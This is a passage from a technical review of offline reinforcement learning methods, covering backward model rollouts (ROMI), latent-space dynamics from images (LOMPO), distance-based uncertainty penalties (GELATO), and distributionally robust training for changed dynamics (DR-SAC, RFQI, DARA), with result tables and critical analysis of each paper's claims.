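Another test compared the scores of a trained policy's actions with those of random actions. Replacing the model's predictions with those of the true simulator hardly changed the scores, so prediction error was not a serious problem in this test, although random actions are an easy case. *Beyond Penalization* uses diffusion models instead of VAEs for both the recorded actions and the distribution of states.

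### ROMI: rollouts that end in recorded states

MOPO's rollouts run forwards from a recorded state, so they may end in states the data do not cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces ROMI, which runs rollouts backwards from a recorded state $s'$, generating actions and earlier states that could have led to it.

A CVAE models $p(a|s')$, the distribution of actions that might have led to state $s'$. A separate Gaussian ensemble models the dynamics, predicting the previous state and the reward from $s'$ and $a$. Wang and colleagues train seven networks, keep the best five and pick one at random at each step. Rollouts last one step on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and five steps elsewhere. The simulated transitions go into a second buffer, and BCQ or CQL trains on a mixture of real and simulated data.

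A false transition can do more harm in a forward rollout than in a backward one. Suppose a maze dataset contains no collisions, so the model has no examples of walls. A forward rollout may pass through a wall into a region whose value the critic overestimates, and the policy then learns to head for that region. A backward rollout into the same region only trains the policy to return from there to a recorded state, which does no harm if the policy never visits the region.

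The argument is weaker when a backward rollout passes through a wall and reaches another *recorded* state, because the policy may then learn an impossible shortcut from a state it is likely to visit. Short rollouts reduce this risk but do not remove it. In their analysis, Wang and colleagues treat rollouts between recorded states as safe, which holds only if the predicted transitions are possible.

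The table gives average scores on six Maze2D datasets, in which a simple agent moves through a maze, and on six AntMaze datasets:

| Training data for BCQ | Maze2D | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| With forward rollouts | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| With backward rollouts, uniformly random actions | 105.0 | – |
| With backward rollouts, actions from a cloned policy | – | 31.4 |
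| With backward rollouts, actions from the CVAE | – | 42.3 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the CVAE, which adds about 11 points over a policy trained to predict the recorded action from $s'$. About two-fifths of that gain comes from one large maze, where the score was 41.2 with the CVAE and 14.2 without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were three seeds and standard deviations of up to 16 points. The much larger gain on Maze2D did not require a CVAE. Random actions worked there because the reverse model was accurate enough to predict the state that preceded each one.

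In Maze2D, the rollouts can also improve a method that already constrains its actions. The recorded agent never stops at the goal, so BCQ alone reaches it and then moves back and forth around it. With ROMI's backward rollouts, BCQ learns to stay near the goal.

Predicting backwards can be harder than predicting forwards. On HalfCheetah, the reverse model's squared error was between 2 and 11 times as large as the forward model's, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as comparably accurate. This may be because different earlier states can lead to nearly the same next state, and a Gaussian model averages them. A latent variable might help here, but ROMI uses one only for the actions.

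ROMI addresses state shift by adding routes from unrecorded states back to recorded ones, but it still relies on BCQ or CQL to handle action shift. It also needs the dataset to contain good states to work back from, and it cannot discover a goal outside the data.

### LOMPO: latent dynamics from images

When the observations are camera images, predicting every pixel with a whole ensemble of networks is expensive. LOMPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, makes its predictions in the latent space of a variational model. An encoder turns each image $x_t$, together with the previous latent state and action, into a latent state $z_t$. Training maximises

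$$\sum_t\;\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(x_{t+1}|z_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{t+1}|x_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\|\,\hat T_k(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The dynamics model $\hat T_k$ replaces the prior, so the KL term trains it to predict, from the current latent state and action, what the encoder will output once the next image arrives. Each step uses one model, $k$, chosen at random from an ensemble. This keeps all the models in the same latent space and takes little more compute than training one.

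The policy then trains on an equal mixture of encoded real transitions and rollouts in the latent space. Each rollout reward includes a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for disagreement between the models:

$$\tilde r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log\hat T_k(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\big]$$

LOMPO's penalty discourages both unfamiliar actions and rollouts into unfamiliar states, so it addresses both kinds of shift if disagreement between its models tracks their errors. But the models share an encoder and a recurrent network, and an error in either may affect all their predictions without producing disagreement.

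Rafailov and colleagues tested LOMPO on a walking robot, a claw turning a valve, a hand flipping a pen and an arm opening a door. SLAC learns a latent space but uses it only to summarise images. LMBRL also trains on latent rollouts, but without a penalty. The table averages three datasets for each of the first three tasks and two for the door:

| Method | Walking | Valve | Pen | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
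| Behaviour cloning from images | 10.9 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 84.8 |
| CQL from images | 33.4 | 26.9 | 40.2 | 0 |
| SLAC (latent space only) | 14.7 | 68.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| LMBRL (latent rollouts) | 48.5 | 86.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| LOMPO (latent rollouts and penalty) | 80.8 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 47.9 |

The penalty is essential for the pen and door tasks but makes little difference on the valve task. A learned latent space is not enough by itself, since SLAC outperforms CQL only on the valve task. None of these comparisons replaces the latent model with another way of compressing images, so they do not test whether it has to be variational.

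On the door task, LOMPO averaged 95.7 with mixed data but 0 with expert data, where behaviour cloning scored 97.4. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to dynamics being difficult to learn from narrow expert data. A dynamics model needs examples of what happens when an action is wrong, and expert data contain few of them.

They also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, using 1,000 recorded runs from another project, most of which were exploration unrelated to the task. The reward came from an image classifier trained on 200 labelled pictures. LOMPO pushed the drawer in 24 of 25 attempts and closed it fully in 19, while SLAC, LMBRL and a method that plans by predicting video failed every time. The classifier may explain the incomplete closures, because it sometimes gave a reward when the drawer was still slightly open.

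### Measuring uncertainty by distance

A dynamics model can also be penalised according to how far a state-action pair lies from the recorded ones. Ordinary distance is a poor guide when two nearby positions are on opposite sides of a wall. In GELATO, Tennenholtz and Mannor encode each pair into the latent space of a variational dynamics model and average the distance to its five nearest recorded neighbours.

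They measure this distance by how much the *predicted next state* changes along a path between two latent points. If the decoder outputs a mean $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ and there is one latent coordinate, the distance is

$$d(z_1,z_2)=\int_{z_1}^{z_2}\sqrt{\mu'(z)^2+\sigma'(z)^2}\;dz$$

On a ramp of steepness 8 with constant $\sigma$, the latent points −0.1 and +0.1 are 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance but 1.6 apart by this measure. With more coordinates, the derivatives become Jacobian matrices $J$, and the local measure of length is $J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$. The distance between two points is then the length of the shortest path between them. GELATO also averages over several decoders to capture uncertainty from missing data.

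In a grid world with four rooms, the resulting distances followed the route an agent would have to walk, while straight-line distances in the latent space did not. On nine D4RL datasets, the published returns convert to these average normalised scores:

| Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|
| Straight-line latent distance | 25.5 |
| Ensemble-based uncertainty (MOPO) | 31.3 |
| Shortest-path latent distance (GELATO) | 32.8 |

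The first and last rows use the same kind of latent model, so comparing them shows the effect of the geometry but not of the VAE. GELATO beats straight-line distance on eight of the nine datasets. Its lead over MOPO is small, and on Hopper medium-expert its return of 574 was far below the data's average of 1,849. The advantage was larger in simulated driving, where Tennenholtz and Mannor trained on only five episodes per task.

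Like LOMPO's penalty, this one covers unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. Its main drawback is the time spent searching for shortest paths, which made it about five times slower than using the decoder's variance.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to score the state-action pair by a model's loss. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a vector-quantised VAE, which replaces the continuous latent with entries from a learned codebook. On 100,000 samples, the loss was almost zero for recorded pairs and much higher for pairs far from them. The test used random pairs and recorded pairs with added noise, so it doesn't show whether the loss would also be high for a plausible-looking pair halfway between two recorded ones.

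## Preparing for changed dynamics at deployment

A policy that stays close to good data can still fail if the environment changes after the data are collected. Suppose a warehouse robot's logs contain two ways of pushing a crate towards a ledge. A push of 0.5 leaves the crate right at the edge and earns 10, while a push of 0.3 leaves it slightly short and earns 8. The VAE generates both pushes and the critic values both correctly, so BCQ picks 0.5. If the floor is then polished, that push sends the crate over the ledge and earns nothing, while the gentler one still earns 8. An action constraint can't prevent this, because the harmful push is common in the data.

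BCQ's guarantee relies on recorded transitions showing exactly where an action leads. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, prove that the guarantee fails when the data come from one environment and the policy runs in another. The Bellman targets are then wrong for some state-action pairs even if the data contain them. *Beyond OOD State Actions* likewise concludes that staying within the support of a dataset that mixes several environments does not guarantee zero extrapolation error.

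One way to prepare is to train for the worst of many possible changes, which needs no data from the new environment. The other is to collect a little data there and use it to select or correct the old data.

### The worst case over a KL ball

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. DR-SAC (distributionally robust soft actor-critic), the method of Cui and colleagues, builds this set around the nominal distribution $p^0$, which produced the data. The set is a "ball" that contains every distribution whose KL divergence from $p^0$ is at most a radius $\delta$. The critic's target uses the worst member:

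$$y=r+\gamma\inf_{p\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p^0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, including SAC's entropy bonus.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 2, with equal probability. The ordinary expected value is 6. With $\delta=0.1$, the worst distribution in the ball gives the bad state a probability of 72 per cent, and the expected value falls to about 4.24. With $\delta=0.5$, it falls to 2.4. Once $\delta$ reaches $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the bad state, and the expected value is 2.

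Searching over all distributions would be impossible with continuous states, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown number, $\beta$:

$$\inf_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[V(s')\big]=\sup_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}$$

The expectation on the right involves only the nominal distribution. In the example, the best $\beta$ is about 8.5, which gives $5.09-0.85=4.24$, the same answer as before. If the next-state values are normally distributed, the worst case is their mean minus $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations. DR-SAC therefore penalises actions whose outcomes vary a lot in value.

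Two properties of the set affect which changes the policy is prepared for. First, the worst case is chosen separately for each state and action. A polished floor is slippery everywhere, but the worst case may combine a slippery floor in one state with a sticky one in the next, so the policy may become more cautious than any single physical change requires. Second, a KL ball can only change the odds of outcomes that were already possible, because the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes an outcome with zero nominal probability. If the 0.5 push had no chance of sending the crate over the ledge on the old floor, no radius would include the fall.

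### Why one recorded next state is not enough

With continuous states, a dataset almost never contains the same state and action twice, so each pair has one recorded next state. Putting that single value into the dual form gives

$$\sup_{\beta\ge0}\big\{V(s')-\beta\delta\big\}=V(s')$$

because the best choice is $\beta=0$. The radius has no effect. If half the records in the example lead to the state worth 10 and half to the state worth 2, their targets average 6, as in ordinary Q-learning.

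This is a case of the double-sampling problem. The logarithm sits outside the expectation, so an algorithm needs several next states from the same pair before it can compute the target. DR-SAC generates them with a next-state VAE of the kind described in the previous section. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Update the VAE on recorded transitions.
2. For each recorded pair $(s,a)$, generate several next states.
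3. Take five gradient steps on a network $g(s,a)$, which outputs a value of $\beta$ for each pair, to raise the average of the dual expression.
4. Update a state-value network as in SAC.
5. Move the critics towards $r$ plus the discounted dual value.
6. Update the actor and the entropy weight as in SAC.

The network $g$ lets DR-SAC avoid a separate search for $\beta$ at every state-action pair. On Pendulum, training with separate searches took 260 minutes for 8,000 steps, while DR-SAC took 4.7 minutes for 10,000 steps and was about as robust. SAC took 1.7 minutes.

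DR-SAC has no model of the behaviour policy and no action constraint. It limits action shift only by using the lowest estimate from two or five critics. Its training data contained many random actions, and on narrow expert data it would probably also need an action constraint.

### What the ball contains in a deterministic simulator

Pendulum, Reacher and HalfCheetah are deterministic, so the nominal distribution for each state and action puts all its probability on one next state, and a KL ball around it contains no other distribution. With a perfect transition model, DR-SAC would generate that same next state every time, and its targets would be the same as SAC's. Any robustness on these tasks must come from the VAE's errors, which scatter the generated states around the true one.

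If that scatter is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ball includes shifts of the next state of up to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma$. For example, if the generated values of a joint's velocity have $\sigma = 0.05$, a radius of $\delta = 0.5$ covers shifts of up to 0.05 in that velocity. If longer training halved $\sigma$, the same radius would cover shifts only half as large. A given radius therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed physical shift, and a more accurate VAE gives less protection at the same radius.

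This can still be useful because the VAE probably predicts worst during fast movements and contact with the ground, where a change in mass or friction may also matter most. But the method doesn't ensure that its errors resemble the changes the robot will encounter.

The VAE's loss could also remove real randomness. Cui and colleagues give the loss as the squared error plus the KL term with a weight of 1. At that weight, a model that perfectly separates two equally likely next states can have a lower loss than a collapsed model only if the two states are more than about 1.7 apart. Smaller random effects may disappear from the samples, and the robustness that the KL ball was meant to provide may be lost with them.

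The paper's regret bound limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best robust one, but it assumes that the VAE and the true transitions have the same support. In a deterministic environment, the VAE would therefore have to generate exactly one next state. The bound also contains a factor of at least $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. For $V_{\max}=100$, that factor is at least about $10^{87}$.

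### Results on five tasks

Cui and colleagues trained each method on data from the unaltered environment and then changed the environment at test time. These are some of their main results:

| Task | Change at test time | Result | Radius $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | length changed by 20% | DR-SAC 35% better than SAC | 0.5 |
| Cartpole | observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 | DR-SAC over 75% better than SAC and DDPG | 0.75 |
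| LunarLander | engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC 240, every other method under 180 | 0.25 |
| Reacher | observation noise | DR-SAC best at every noise level | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | damping of the back joints changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC above 6,300, SAC falls below 5,950 | 0.2 |

The LunarLander result is the most convincing. DR-SAC also scored 240 with normal engines, so the change cost it almost nothing.

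The paper's headline figure, a reward 9.8 times SAC's, comes from one LunarLander setting, with engine power reduced by 30 per cent. The ratio can become very large when the weaker method scores close to zero. If DR-SAC had scored 200 there, SAC would have scored about 20. LunarLander scores can also be negative, so their ratios have little meaning. On HalfCheetah, the gap in the table is only about 6 per cent, and the largest reported gap is 10 per cent, with the stiffness of the front joints changed by 80 per cent.

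Tuning the radius gave the method an advantage. For each task, Cui and colleagues tried between three and ten values and kept the one with the best overall robustness. This requires testing in altered environments, which a user can't do without knowing what will change. The smallest radius they tried was 0.1. A run with VAE samples and a radius of zero would show how much of the gain comes just from training on slightly scattered next states.

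Observation noise falls outside the theory because it changes what the agent sees but not the transitions. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested observation noise, so DR-SAC's good results on noisy observations are useful evidence. A KL ball around the transitions does not explain these results. They are possibly good because a policy trained to avoid outcomes that vary widely in value also depends less on exact observations.

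### Diffusion models and flows as generators

Cui and colleagues also tried a diffusion model and a normalising flow in place of the VAE. On Pendulum, the diffusion model was about as robust as the VAE but took at least 4.5 times as long to train. The flow was unstable even in the unaltered environment. They do not claim that a VAE is best for every task.

In a deterministic task, this comparison mainly measures the generators' errors and speed. It cannot show which generator best represents random outcomes, because there are none. A task with randomness, such as one where a foot sometimes slips, would be a better test of a more accurate model.

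The DR-SAC paper describes the method as largely insensitive to the size of the latent variable. Of the five sizes tested on Pendulum, DR-SAC kept its advantage over SAC with 5 to 20 dimensions, which implies that it lost some of that advantage with 1 or 50. Users should therefore check the spread of the generated states as well as their accuracy.

### RFQI: total variation and a fail state

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance between transition distributions by total variation instead. Its method, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), assumes that the environment has a fail state, such as a fallen robot, where the agent remains forever and earns no reward. Within a radius $\rho$, the worst case can move probability $\rho$ from the best outcomes to the fail state, even if the recorded action never led there. In the earlier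 example with values of 10 and 2, a radius of 0.1 lowers the expected value from 6 to 5. Such a set could include the crate's fall.

The practical algorithm is BCQ with a different target:

$$y=r-\gamma\max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),0\}+\gamma(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$$

Here $V(s')$ is BCQ's weighted maximum over generated actions, and the network $g$ is trained to minimise the average of $\max\{g-V,0\}-(1-\rho)g$. Because the expectation is not inside a logarithm, one recorded next state per state-action pair is enough. RFQI therefore needs a VAE to generate actions but not to model transitions.

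In a deterministic environment, the best $g(s,a)$ equals $V(s')$, and the target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$$

This is ordinary BCQ with a lower discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, the radius that worked best on Hopper, the discount falls to 0.495, so a reward five steps away keeps 3 per cent of its weight instead of 95 per cent. A lower discount also makes the critic more stable. In the two-state example from the first section, values grew without limit at $\gamma=0.99$ if the network overrated an unseen pair by just over one per cent, whereas at 0.495 it would have to overrate the pair by a factor of two.

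RFQI's gains on these simulators may therefore come partly from a shorter horizon and a steadier critic. Running BCQ with a discount of 0.495 would test this, but Panaganti and colleagues used 0.99 for both methods.

Their baseline, which they call FQI, is BCQ itself, so the results also show how a VAE-constrained policy copes with altered dynamics:

| Task and data | Change at test time | BCQ | RFQI |
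|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 30% random actions | foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL medium | joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah, D4RL medium | joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

In "Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data", RFQI did no better than BCQ when the torque range or thigh stiffness changed on Hopper, or when joint damping or friction changed on HalfCheetah. The paper suggests that the data contained too little information about the effects of those changes.

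RFQI's theorem bounds the gap between the learned policy and the best robust policy, but it requires data that cover the states and actions of every policy in the nominal environment. One term in the bound has a factor of $16/(\rho(1-\gamma)^3)$, which is 32 million at these settings. The theorem shows that the method works with enough data and suitable networks, but it gives no useful estimate of how much data is needed for a robot.

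The fail state has a value of zero, so it is a worst case only if values are never negative. Pendulum's rewards are all zero or negative, which makes the fail state the best possible outcome there, and RFQI cannot make the targets pessimistic. The task poses another problem, since the BCQ baseline also failed in the unaltered environment.

### Training time and the choice of radius

DR-SAC is much faster than RFQI. Cui and colleagues list these training times in minutes:

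| Method | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| BCQ (as FQI) | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

RFQI is slow mainly because it takes 1,000 gradient steps on $g$ for every update, whereas DR-SAC takes five. When RFQI also took five steps, it trained on LunarLander in 12 minutes, but its score in the unaltered environment fell from 201 to 176.

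The comparison of robustness is less fair. On Cartpole, LunarLander and Reacher, Cui and colleagues set RFQI's radius $\rho$ to the value of $\delta$ that worked best for DR-SAC, although the two radii use different distance measures. For example, with values of 10 and 2, a radius of 0.1 gives 4.24 under one measure and 5 under the other. Panaganti and colleagues had searched separately for $\rho$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and a similar search might have improved RFQI's results here.

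### Using data from the new environment

A few transitions from the new environment can reduce the guesswork about what will change. Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022), in *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on a million transitions from Hopper or Walker2d. They then tested the policies on versions with a 50 per cent heavier torso and 25 or 50 per cent more friction, where all three methods performed poorly.

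One remedy is to filter the old data before training. A network learns to score each old transition from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those that resemble 10,000 transitions from the new environment. BCQ then trains only on transitions that score at least 0.1. One version of the filter compares only states, and another compares states, actions and next states.

The version that compares states alone did best in all four altered environments, which is surprising because states alone contain no direct information about where an action leads. The other version fell behind CQL on Hopper and TD3+BC on Walker2d. Filtering also helped when the two environments were identical, and in that setting both versions clearly beat every baseline on Hopper. The filter may therefore work mainly by selecting states that a skilled policy visits, since a fully trained agent had collected the new data.

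The gain is hard to judge for two reasons. Abolfazli and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which a user could identify only by testing in the new environment. They also did not test a policy trained directly on the 10,000 new transitions, although these came from a skilled agent and might have been enough for behaviour cloning.

*Beyond OOD State Actions* uses two conditional VAEs for the same problem. One models the behaviour policy and keeps the actor within its support. The other models transitions in the new environment, so that the critic can avoid learning from old transitions that would be unlikely there. With a tenth of the usual data plus a large dataset with altered dynamics, this method reached 74.4 per cent of the best score that other methods achieved with all the usual data on nine D4RL tasks. Adding the altered data brought little benefit to most existing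 methods, and in several cases it lowered the score.

DARA keeps the old transitions but changes their rewards. It lowers the reward of a transition that was likely in the old environment and is unlikely in the new one. For the warehouse robot, that would penalise the records in which a push of 0.5 leaves the crate at the edge. The correction works with many offline algorithms, and its developers tested it in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new transitions. It uses states from the old data to widen the coverage of a small new dataset. A score-based model, which is related to diffusion models, then creates transitions that match the new dynamics.

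Even a small sample of transitions from the new environment is useful for checking DR-SAC. The user can generate next states with the VAE for the recorded state-action pairs and see whether the real next states fall within the spread of the generated ones. If they fall well outside it, a larger KL ball will not help, because the ball only reweights states that the VAE generates.
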